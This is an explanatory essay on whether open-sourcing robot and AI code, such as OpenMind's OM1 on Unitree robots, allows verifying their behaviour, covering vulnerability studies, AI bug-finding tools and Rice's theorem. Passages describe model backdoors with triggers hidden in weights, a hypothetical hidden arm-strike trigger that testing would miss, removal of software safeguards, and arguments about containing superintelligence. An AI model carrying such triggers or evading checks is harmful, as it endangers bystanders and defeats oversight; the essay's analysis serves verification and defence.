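# Publishing the source code of robots and AI systems as a way to verify their behaviour before trusting them

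## What is published when a robot or an AI system is called open source?

Open-source software is software whose authors publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and pass it on. The term dates from 1998. Linux, the Firefox browser and much of modern robotics grew out of the practice. Many robotics laboratories build on ROS (the Robot Operating System), a free set of libraries and drivers that lets the programs inside a robot exchange messages. For most of that history, people defended open source on grounds of cost, shared labour and independence from a single supplier. Some makers of robots and AI systems now also offer it as a reason to trust a machine before anyone has watched it work.

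Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineer, founded and runs OpenMind, a San Francisco startup that builds robots. In *How do you trust a robot you've never met?* (2025), a commentary for *Fortune*, he wrote that the robots and the software they run are open source. Nobody has to take his word for what is inside, he argued, because "you can read the code". The rest of his case also depends on people being able to inspect how the robots work. The robots fetch their rules of conduct from a public blockchain when they start, and their AI modules exchange messages in plain language. OpenMind logs those messages so that a person can later find out why something happened, such as a tomato ending up on the floor.

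Steven Palma (2026), in *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe*, makes a broader case for openness. Palma works at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and publishes LeRobot, a software library for robot learning. In response to fears that open robotics will help people with bad intentions, he argues that keeping code secret gives little protection, because people can download code but not actuators, batteries or a factory. He adds that openness lets researchers audit the systems and universities test the makers' claims, whereas the public knows only what the maker of a closed system chooses to report. He cites the precedent of cryptography, where ciphers that designers published for others to attack won out over those that people were asked to take on trust.

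Both men work for companies that publish robot software, and OpenMind also sells robots that run it, which is a reason to check the claim but hardly a reason to think it false. Palma concedes that transparency makes risk visible without removing it, and his argument holds if a few capable outsiders look at the code. Liphardt's argument is more demanding. He is addressing someone on a pavement next to an unfamiliar four-foot robot, and that person's question has to be answerable from the code. The cipher is also an unusually favourable precedent, because its published algorithm is short and is all that needs to be judged. Whether a robot is similar depends on what its maker has published.

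### What there is to publish

Programmers write source code in a language such as Python or Go, but a processor cannot execute that text directly. For Go, a program called a compiler translates the text into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. A binary is nearly unreadable without special tools. With Python, the user usually has the source code itself, and another program runs it. Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. In a robot, the motors, the radio and the battery controller may each have their own firmware, which manufacturers mostly ship as binaries.

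A neural network fits none of this very well. Its behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data (the texts, images or recorded movements it learns from). The source code around a network can be short. It specifies how to multiply the numbers together, and someone who understands every line still can't tell from it whether the network will make a robot stop for a child.

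Hidden functionality is anything a product does that its maker has not disclosed to the user, whether deliberate spying or a diagnostic upload that someone forgot to document. A backdoor is hidden functionality that gives someone access or control, or that changes a model's behaviour in response to a particular input or condition, called the trigger. In ordinary code, a backdoor might be a second password that always works, which a reader could in principle find because it leaves some trace in the text, such as a comparison. In a trained model, it might be a phrase that makes an assistant start following different orders. That phrase need not appear anywhere a person can read, since training may encode it only in slight adjustments to the weights.

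### Open source, open weights and fully open

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open source for conventional software since 1998. Under this definition, a developer must supply the source code and must not restrict who may use the program or for what purpose. But companies began to call AI models open source when they had released only the weights, sometimes under licences that barred certain uses. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example.

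Two narrower terms describe how much of a model its developer has published. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the training data and training code. The Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, one of which is used in the robot described below, are open-weight. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models do.

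In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the Initiative calls data information, all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The data requirement caused the dispute over the definition. Developers must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and must list the data that others can obtain freely or for a fee, but they do not have to release the data itself.

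The Initiative reasoned that developers often cannot lawfully share their training data, such as medical records or text whose copyright status differs between countries, and that very few models would qualify under a stricter rule. Critics, including people at the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation, answered that training data are to a model roughly what source code is to a program.

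Much of that dispute concerned the freedom to modify a system. For verifying one, the critics seem to have the better case, because "substantially equivalent" is a loose standard. Someone could rebuild a model from its data description, find that the copy matches the original on every ordinary test, and learn nothing about a trigger that the original had acquired from a handful of undisclosed training documents. Palma in effect agrees with the critics, since he says outsiders need weights, datasets and training code to confirm a laboratory's result, whereas Liphardt mentions only code.

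### OM1 on a Unitree robot

OpenMind is a good test case because it has published a lot. Its main product is OM1, a program that runs continuously on a robot, collects sensor data, passes it to AI models and turns their outputs into commands. The company does not make the robot's body. The set it opened for preorder consists of a robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, a Jetson Thor computer from Nvidia, and the BrainPack, OpenMind's add-on unit of sensors and electronics (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). So when Liphardt writes of the robots OpenMind builds, he means other companies' robots to which OpenMind adds software and electronics.

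Suppose someone asks a Unitree robot dog to shake a paw. OpenMind's *OM1* instructions, written when the program was in Python, describe the loop for an example agent. The agent turns camera images into text captions and sends them to a large language model, which returns commands for movement, speech and facial expression. OpenMind has since rewritten the program in Go and stopped maintaining the Python version. The newer front page of the *OM1* code repository shows the few lines that handle the model's answer. When the answer is "shake paw", the code checks that it is connected to the robot's own motion software and calls a function there named Hello. A reader can confirm this in seconds, but the published text doesn't show what led the model to choose a paw shake or how the leg will move.

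The model that makes the choices usually runs on somebody else's server. *OpenMind launches OM1 Beta open-source, robot-agnostic operating system* (The Robot Report, 2025) listed support in the first public test version for models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, plus outside services that convert between speech and text. OpenMind has since added Anthropic, Meta and others. Anyone can read the prompts, the standing instructions that OM1 sends to the model, because they are in public configuration files. But a provider can replace a model on its server without any change to OM1, and the robot may then answer the same request differently.

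OM1 can also use a model on the robot itself. In the notes for version 1.0.0, OpenMind announced support for Qwen3-30B running on the Thor computer, with a response limit of 3.2 seconds. When both a cloud answer and a local answer are available, the local model, whose weights anyone may download, determines the final one. That release was still written in Python, and OpenMind notes that several Python capabilities are still under development in Go, so anyone checking a particular robot has to find out which version it runs.

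The software that controls a robot's body may be closed. According to Unitree's *System architecture diagram*, part of its developer documentation for the G1 humanoid, the education version has two built-in computers. The first, PC1, runs Unitree's motion control program and "is not open to the public". Developers may program only the second. Weston Robot's G1 guide also marks PC1 as inaccessible. The robot needs the closed program to stand. In the start-up procedure in OpenMind's *Unitree G1 Humanoid*, the user hangs the robot from a gantry, lowers it to the ground and keeps it clipped on, because it will fall over until a button press starts Unitree's motion control.

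| Layer | What a user can read | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| BrainPack hardware | Design files, parts list and assembly instructions, for non-commercial use | Which extra sensors, speakers and ports the robot has |
| OM1 | The source code, under the permissive MIT licence, and the prompts | What reaches the language model, and how its answers become commands |
| OpenMind's navigation package | The source code, also under the MIT licence | The map, the route and docking at a charger |
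| Language model in the cloud | Usually only the provider's interface; a few providers also publish weights | What the robot says and which action it attempts |
| Language model on the robot (Qwen3-30B) | The weights, without the training data | The final answer when cloud and local models both respond |
| OpenMind's cloud services | OpenMind's descriptions of them | Voice, some navigation, and remote control by a human operator |
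| Unitree's motion program and firmware | The commands that other software may send | Balance, gait, and how the limbs carry out each command |

The code for the navigation row is in OpenMind's *OM1 ROS2 SDK*, which covers both the robot dog and the humanoid. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes the G1's own software as open-source middleware combined with proprietary control software.

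"You can read the code" is thus true of the layers between the language model and the legs. Those layers matter. In OpenMind's *Overview* of the system, for example, the company promises that its face-blurring software runs on the robot and that unblurred frames never leave the device, and source code is exactly the place to check a promise like that. The check would cover OpenMind's software and stop there. Unitree's software on the same robot has its own channel for sending audio, video and laser scans to Unitree's app, and the blurring code settles nothing about that channel. (Unitree states that the G1 contacts its cloud service only after the user authorises it; Mayoral-Vilches found persistent connections without explicit consent.)

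OpenMind uses the word "open" in different senses for different layers of its own system. The company calls the BrainPack open-source on the OM1 page. Yet the licence in its repository of design files, *BrainPack for Unitree G1, Unitree Go2, and LimX Tron 1*, allows people to study and build the unit for non-commercial purposes only, which breaks the Open Source Initiative's rule against restricting uses. OpenMind also reserves any use of the design "in connection with paid services". On a strict reading, a commercial testing laboratory would need OpenMind's permission to build a unit from the drawings for inspection.

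### Opening the closed layers afterwards

A buyer with enough skill can try to open up a robot that the manufacturer sold as a closed system. In 2024, one research team described trying this with a commercial humanoid service robot. Such robots record their surroundings, and the team was worried that with proprietary software, nobody outside the manufacturer can vouch for where the recordings go or whether they arrive unaltered. The researchers ranked the data streams by sensitivity, then used basic data and network analysis tools to work out how each sensor or feature operated. They could modify some features until the data stream was verifiable, but had to replace other sensors and systems. The work took extensive technical knowledge, and the team had not yet confirmed that the result would work in the sensitive settings they had in mind.

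Replacement is possible, but an owner who chooses it has verified a different robot from the one the maker sold. The same is true of walking on the G1. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* lists two alternative walking controllers for the robot, GR00T and Holosoma. The G1 accepts commands at that level, and OpenMind's guide shows a message format that sets position, speed and torque for individual motors. Such controllers are typically trained networks themselves, so the owner replaces a program that nobody outside Unitree can read with weights that anyone can download. This is an improvement, though a smaller one than it sounds. The firmware in the motors is still Unitree's.

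### What has to hold before reading justifies trust

Four separate conditions must all hold before someone can conclude that a machine will behave well because its code is public and looks fine.

To verify a behaviour, people need everything it depends on to be published. OpenMind's repositories may contain most of what a person needs to find out whether OM1 itself stores conversations, but they won't be enough to find out how hard the G1's hand can close on a child's fingers, because that depends on Unitree's software and hardware.

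A competent reader must be likely to notice the problem. This requires someone with the time and a reason to read the code, and a flaw that such a person would notice even if its author tried to disguise it. About 2,900 GitHub users have starred the OM1 repository and 58 watch it for changes, but these figures don't show whether anyone has searched the code for hidden functionality.

The machine must run the code its maker published. The move from Python to Go has made this slightly harder for users to confirm. The old launch command pointed at the source files, so the text on the disk was more or less the program. OpenMind now recommends that users download a ready-made binary, although anyone with the Go tools can still build one from source in a few commands. The company also describes an update service that fetches new software and restarts the robot's programs, and a second service that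 updates the first automatically. After an update, the robot may no longer run the code that somebody has read.

Finally, it must be possible to predict what the machine does from the published text. The paw-shaking lines meet this condition, because the same answer from the model leads to the same function call every time. But the model's answer itself mostly can't be predicted this way, and publishing more helps less than one might hope. Even if a developer released every weight, training document and script, and a user confirmed that the robot runs exactly those weights, there might still be no way to work out from them what the robot will do when a stranger gives it an instruction nobody has tried before.

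## Who reads published code, and does that help defenders or attackers?

The usual reason for expecting someone to notice a flaw in published code is Linus's law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The programmer Eric Raymond, whose late-1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* described how volunteers built Linux, made this claim and named it after Linus Torvalds, who started the project. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) also quotes the longer, more careful version: if a project has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly work out what almost every problem is, and someone, perhaps a different person, will find the fix obvious.

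Raymond's process starts with a user who runs into a problem. That suits crashes and wrong results. But a vulnerability, meaning a mistake that an attacker can exploit, often causes no trouble in normal use. The program works for everybody until someone sends it input that no ordinary user would send. Millions of users may therefore add almost nothing to the search, and what counts is how many people go looking. (This concerns honest mistakes. Whoever planted the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, also took care to disguise it.)

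### How long flaws stay in public view

OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. On 31 December 2011 its developers added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. The code did not compare the stated length with the real one, so anyone could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

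The developer who wrote the feature had left out the check, and the colleague who reviewed his change didn't notice. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently discovered the flaw in spring 2014, and Codenomicon named it Heartbleed. By the time OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April, the faulty code had been public for two years and three months. A large part of the web depended on the library, but only one person worked on it full time, and its foundation had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

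The OpenSSL case is in a sense consistent with Raymond's law, which assumes that enough people examine the code, because too few examined OpenSSL's. Read that way, though, the law doesn't help someone decide in advance which project to trust. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, Schneier repeats a warning he first gave in 1999 that security researchers are busy and fickle, and that publishing code does not mean any of them will examine it. He could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated, whereas many very good engineers had looked at the security code in Linux.

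Two years and three months was a short lifetime for an OpenSSL vulnerability. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long vulnerabilities lasted in 11 open projects written mainly in C or C++. They collected 5,914 catalogued vulnerabilities for which they could identify the change that fixed each one. Most had no record of when the mistake entered the code, so the researchers estimated the date by taking a weighted average of when developers had last changed the lines in and around the fix. The estimate for a single flaw can be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel out in an average. On 1,171 flaws whose origin was on record, the method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days.

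| Project | Mean lifetime of a flaw | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the browser code behind Chrome) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| PHP (a programming language for websites) | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
| Tcpdump (a tool that records network traffic) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All flaws in the 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

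GitHub, the largest host of open code, reached a similar figure from more than 45,000 active projects. It found that flaws often stay hidden for more than four years before anyone discloses them, according to Help Net Security's *Open source vulnerabilities go undetected for over four years*.

Chromium's figure may be low partly because Google employs many of its developers and pays outsiders who report flaws. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of flaws closely follow the average age of a project's code, so part of the difference may come from Chromium's developers replacing their code more often.

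The lifetimes fit an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 1,041 days. On this curve, code that nobody has touched for six years has lost roughly three quarters of the flaws that people will ever find in it. But a flaw that has survived for six years is no more likely to be found soon than one introduced yesterday. The true lifetimes are probably longer, since researchers can't measure flaws that nobody has found yet.

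It is less clear whether published code is becoming more secure. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. They think it more likely that developers were adding flaws about as fast as they removed them than that they were clearing out old ones, which should also have changed the shape of the distribution of ages. The shape stayed the same. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, are more optimistic. They followed OpenBSD, a free operating system, over 22 years and Firefox over nine, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

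### Whether more developers means fewer flaws

Meneely tested Linus's law on three open-source projects. For each source file, he counted how many people had changed it in the 16 or 24 months before a release, then checked whether the developers later had to fix a vulnerability in it.

| Project | Developers | Files studied | Files with a later vulnerability | Developers per file, no known vulnerability | Developers per vulnerable file |
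|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 557 | 10,454 | 284 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| PHP | 84 | 776 | 44 | 1 | 6 |
| Wireshark (a network analyser) | 19 | 2,541 | 67 | 3 | 6 |

In all three projects, more people had worked on the vulnerable files than on the others. In the Linux kernel, 44.4% of the files that nine or more developers had changed were vulnerable, compared with about 3% of all files. But these files made up less than a tenth of the vulnerable ones, so limiting the number of developers per file would not have prevented most of the vulnerabilities. Meneely suggests that files may become more vulnerable when too many developers change them without coordinating.

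This is weak evidence against Raymond. Important files attract many changes, and every change is a chance to make a mistake. Vulnerable files in the Linux kernel averaged 14.2 changes, while the others averaged 4.0. Meneely could also count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found, so a file might look worse because more people had examined it. And he counted people who changed a file rather than people who read it. The totals are perhaps more informative. The Linux kernel, with 557 developers, and Wireshark, with 19, had almost the same share of vulnerable files, about 2.7% and 2.6%.

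### Why openness might make no difference

Attackers can read published code too. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, first argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under reasonable assumptions publication helps attackers and defenders equally. He set out the mathematics again, with its limits, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

Suppose that an hour of testing hits a particular flaw with a small probability ε. The chance that the flaw is still there after t hours is then e^(−εt). Testers remove the easy flaws early, and the ones that remain are mostly hard to hit. Anderson and two colleagues showed that after long testing the density of flaws with probability ε settles at about K/ε, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Adding up the contributions of all the flaws that survive gives the failure rate:

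∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t

So doubling the testing time halves the failure rate. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours will fail about once in the next 10,000.

Suppose publication makes flaws λ times easier to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, so this example uses 4. With closed code, testers and attackers both work without the source, and after 10,000 hours of testing an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw. With open code, 10,000 hours of testing find as many flaws as 40,000 hours without the source. Finding the next flaw would then take about 40,000 hours without the source, but the attacker is also four times faster and needs only about 10,000. The attacker's success rate is λK/(λt), so λ cancels out.

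The result depends on testers and attackers having the same access. A maker has an advantage if its staff test with the source code while outsiders get only the binary: after 10,000 hours of staff testing, an attacker needs 40,000. Anderson answers that a large commercial product has tens of thousands of outside testers, who soon do far more testing than the staff. He says this would hold even if working without the source made bugs 100 times harder to find (λ = 100).

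A startup's humanoid robot does not have so many testers, so the advantage of keeping its code closed may last. The same formula implies that if the maker's staff test for t hours whether or not the code is published, open code is as hard to attack as closed code only when total testing reaches λt hours. If λ is 4, outsiders must contribute three hours of testing for every hour the staff put in. The 58 accounts that watch OM1's repository would have to do an unusual amount of testing to reach that ratio.

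That calculation flatters closed code, because it assumes that the maker tests thoroughly and repairs what it finds. Anderson gives several reasons for doubt. One study found that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems at the eighth report. His own team had often seen vendors keep quiet about flaws until publicity, such as a television report, forced them to act. He also makes a rough comparison that favours openness. Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, whose use should have made it correspondingly more reliable. Anderson infers that Linux started with better code, or that its users tested it more effectively. (Both the products and the figures are some two decades old.)

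### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson said his result was true only in an ideal world, and he found the deviations from it more interesting. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, but a defender must already have removed that particular flaw. He imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who worked for a million hours would find about 1,000, leaving a 99.9% chance that the attacker's flaw was still there.

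Machines also aren't all repaired as soon as a flaw is discovered, though the model assumes they are. Anderson observed that most attacks over networks used flaws that were already public and had patches available. When an open project publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves everyone who hasn't installed the fix worse off than before. Anderson cites the researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that finding and fixing flaws may do harm on balance if there are so many that each repair hardly makes the patched machines safer. The effect of publishing a robot's code therefore depends a lot on whether its owner installs updates.

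Relying on unpaid maintainers is another weakness. In the economic model that Anderson borrows, security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and each participant does less than would be best for all. OpenSSL before 2014 fits this model fairly well. Volunteers also tend to fix what annoys them, so they neglect dull parts such as device drivers and error handling. In a robot, the dull parts include the code that communicates with the battery and motors, and publishing that code doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

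New code has the same effect, because most of the remaining danger comes from code that developers added recently. When OpenMind moved from Python to Go, it replaced code that people had used and perhaps read with code that had no such history. Go checks that a running program doesn't read past the end of a block of data, which would have stopped Heartbleed, but this check can't detect an instruction to move the wrong leg.

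Secrecy does not always help defenders. Banks protected cash machine PINs with processors whose design had stayed fairly obscure for about 20 years. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The processors had been weak all along, and obscurity had mostly delayed the discovery. The flaws researchers have found in Unitree's robots suggest that closed robot software can have the same problem.

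### AI systems as readers

When Anderson wrote, reading code took hours of a skilled person's time. In late 2024 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more flaws the agent had found, mostly in open projects such as the video library FFmpeg. People checked the reports before Google sent them to the maintainers.

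That month the US defence research agency DARPA also held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of widely used open projects, and the teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which is very little for work that had required a specialist.

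In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic credited the model with finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. OpenBSD's developers have a reputation for auditing their code, and it is one of the two systems that Shi and colleagues had found to be growing safer with age. They may well be right about the trend, but a serious flaw can survive throughout a period in which people find steadily fewer flaws.

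In Anderson's formula, a tool that speeds up attackers and defenders equally changes nothing in the long run. Before then, much depends on who gets the tool first. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. How long such a head start lasts depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) cites a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as closed models released four months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

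Defenders also have to fix the bugs they find. In a stage conversation with the chief executive of Cal.com, a scheduling software company, apenwarr said that AI was finding bugs and writing fixes faster than people could review the changes (apenwarr, 2026, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*). He proposed using AI to review them too. Until that works reliably, a project with one maintainer might receive a hundred correct reports in a week and be in more danger than before, because anyone else with the same tool can find the same bugs.

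### Closing the code in response

In April 2026, after five years as an open-source project, Cal.com closed the source code of its main program because of AI tools that scan code for vulnerabilities, according to It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*. FOSS Force reported that Cal.com's co-founder Bailey Pumfleet wrote the next day, "Open source is dead." However, Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company could not risk its customers' data for now but would publish its code again if the situation changed. Cal.diy, a version for hobbyists, remains open source.

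NHS England, which runs England's health service, followed in May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quoted new staff guidance under which all NHS England code repositories "must be private by default" from 11 May, with public access only for an exceptional need and after formal approval. Kimmich and John, who oppose the decision, write that it came after Project Glasswing found vulnerabilities in NHS software. Counts of the repositories NHS England closed range from nearly 200 to over 850.

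Terence Eden, who helped write the NHS's open-source policies, argued in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that it was too late to hide the code because others had already copied it. He added that AI tools are just as effective against closed software, since they can analyse binaries and probe websites.

On 14 May the Government Digital Service and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published guidance titled *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They advise departments to keep code open by default and to close it only where a written threat model shows a credible path to harm. They accept that publication "can modestly reduce attacker uncertainty", and that AI may increase the effect. But they think the main danger is weaknesses that nobody fixes quickly, and that a team that hides its code may feel less urgency about fixing them.

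The replies recommend the same action but disagree about λ. If Eden is right that AI handles binaries as well as source code, λ is close to 1, so closing the code gains almost nothing and publishing it adds hardly any scrutiny. If the government bodies are right that AI may widen the gap, publication matters more to both defenders and attackers. Neither reply includes a measurement of λ. Both point out that others may already hold copies of the code, which is a good argument in NHS England's case but doesn't apply to a robot maker that has never published anything. Such a maker would have to consider how fast it can repair the flaws that readers find and how many owners will install the repairs.

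AI does help with a more basic problem, which is that most people can't read the code. They rely on others to read it, and usually can't tell whether anyone has. Anderson and his colleague Tyler Moore wrote, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), that developers get no reward for strengthening their code because most users cannot tell good security from bad. Today the owner of a robot could have an AI system read all of OM1 for a modest sum. If it reports a flaw, another person can confirm it. A clean report means much less, as Anderson's million flaws show, and an owner without technical training can't judge how thorough the search was.

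### Removing the safeguards

People who hold a copy of the code can also change it, and OM1's licence explicitly permits this. An owner who dislikes the rules of conduct that Liphardt's robots download at start-up can delete the lines that fetch them, or remove the software that blurs faces. Closed code makes such changes harder, though a determined owner can sometimes alter the binary.

Palma responds to fears of misuse by arguing that people can download code but not hardware. He supports this partly by comparison with biology, where he says the most effective controls apply when a company synthesises genetic material, a physical step at which it can screen and log orders. He argues that restrictions on publishing mostly hinder the people who study the danger.

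This is a good argument about building robots, but it applies much less to robots already on sale. Someone who buys a G1 gets the actuators, the batteries and the results of Unitree's industrial skill, and after that the software determines much of what the robot will refuse to do. The biological parallel would require sellers to screen buyers of robots or their parts, but that would not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw to take over somebody else's robot.

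Hardware can still limit misuse. If a robot's motors cannot produce enough force to injure someone, no change to OM1 will make them stronger. A force limit in the motors' firmware would also still apply if someone deleted every safeguard in OM1, provided the owner cannot replace the firmware too.

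## Can reading the code reveal behaviour that someone meant to hide?

The flaws in the previous section were mostly accidental. Someone who plants a behaviour can choose when it appears, and will probably pick a situation that nobody tests. Reading the code should help, since the condition that triggers the behaviour has to be somewhere in the program. How much it helps depends a lot on whether the author expected suspicious readers.

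### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis means examining code without running it. A person can do this by reading, and software tools can do parts of it automatically. Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing its behaviour, such as what it outputs, which files it opens, which servers it contacts and how long it takes. Ordinary testing is a simple form of dynamic analysis. Static analysis can in principle cover every possible run, including ones nobody would think to try, but the analyst has to work out the program's behaviour from the code. Dynamic analysis shows that behaviour directly, but only for the runs that somebody observed.

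Suppose a robot's program receives a 64-bit number with every command, and for exactly one value of this number the robot swings its arm at whoever is in front of it. The number has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. A simulator that tried a billion values a second would need about 585 years to test them all, and a physical robot that takes one command a second would need 585 billion years.

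Each random try has a 1 in 2^64 chance of triggering this behaviour, which is the value of ε in Anderson's formula for how flaws survive testing. After 10,000 hours of random tries at a billion a second, there is still a 99.8% chance that nobody has seen the arm swing.

Someone with the source code may find the hidden condition in one line, where the program compares the number it receives with a constant and then calls the function that moves the arm. The time this takes depends on the length of the program and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs. Switching from 64-bit to 128-bit numbers would therefore add little to the reading time, though it would make a tester's search about 18 billion billion times longer.

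The two methods also work well together. A coverage tool records which lines ran during a set of tests, and in this example it would list the line that swings the arm among those that never ran. Large programs contain many such lines, mostly for handling rare errors, so someone still has to read the listed lines to judge whether they are suspicious. Another technique, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values lead to each branch of the program, which is trivial when the branch depends on a simple comparison with a constant.

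### Why no tool can check every program

Nobody can write a checker that takes any program and reports, always correctly and in a finite time, whether that program could ever make a robot hit a person. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem applies to behaviour, such as whether a program ever sends the command to strike. Any text editor can still find out whether a file contains the word "strike", because that is a property of the text.

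The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H's output was yes, D would run forever, and if it was no, D would stop. When given its own text, D would therefore do the opposite of what H predicted, so an H that is always correct can't exist.

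Next, suppose that someone had the perfect strike checker. Take any program A and any input I, and write a new program T with two steps:

1. Run A on I, with no connection to the motors.
2. Swing the arm.

T swings the arm if A stops on I, and otherwise never reaches the second step. Running the strike checker on T would therefore reveal whether A stops on I. A perfect strike checker would solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no perfect strike checker can exist. The same argument rules out perfect checkers for other actions, such as recording a conversation or sending a file.

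The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle someone could follow it until it does. This doesn't help much in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, and many useful programs are simple enough for this. Suppose the last line of a speed controller sends the motors the requested speed or 1.5 metres per second, whichever is lower. A reader can be certain that this line never sends a speed above 1.5 metres per second, whatever the rest of the program does.

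A tool can work the same way if its designer lets it reject every program for which it cannot prove the property. In the 64-bit example, it can treat both outcomes of the comparison as possible, find that one leads to the arm, and reject the program without finding the special value. It would also reject some harmless programs, including T when A runs forever. For a robot, that is usually a good trade, since a false alarm means the developer has to rewrite some code.

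Developers can also make programs easy to check by keeping to a restricted style or by adding notes from which a tool can construct a proof. Go, the language in which OpenMind rewrote OM1, offers a limited form of this. Its compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number, without running the program. Much stronger guarantees are possible, and engineers have formally proved properties of a few real systems, mostly small ones.

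All these methods require somebody to specify in advance what the program must never do, which is a serious limitation when looking for hidden functionality. A proof that the arm never exceeds a certain speed does not show what happens to recordings from the microphone. A person reading the code has no such proof, but might notice the microphone code because it seems out of place.

### Does the theorem show that dangerous AI can't be contained?

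In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint that became a journal article in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues drew a much bigger conclusion from the same mathematics. They ask whether anyone could guarantee that a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people, won't harm humans. They imagine a function that decides whether running any given program on a given input would cause harm. Then they construct a program that runs an arbitrary computation before harming people, the same trick as program T. No algorithm can decide in every case whether that program is harmful, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

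The proof that there is no general test is sound, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion about containment. A person deciding whether to switch on a machine only has to judge one program, and can refuse to run it if it is too hard to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A cautious controller that also blocks some harmless actions fails this definition, even if nobody ever gets hurt. They also claim that testing a program for harm requires simulating it, but a reader can establish the speed controller's limit without simulating anything.

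An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used now weakens their argument. A busy beaver is a very small idealised program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. They pointed out that even among programs with five states, there were about 40 that nobody had managed to prove would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved these cases one at a time.

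Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, works for restricted programs such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence would be useful only without such restrictions, since it would take the state of the whole world as its input and work on problems like epidemics and climate change. This is the stronger part of their argument, because a cautious checker might reject nearly everything that such a system could usefully do. However, how much usefulness people would have to give up is a practical question that computability theory doesn't answer.

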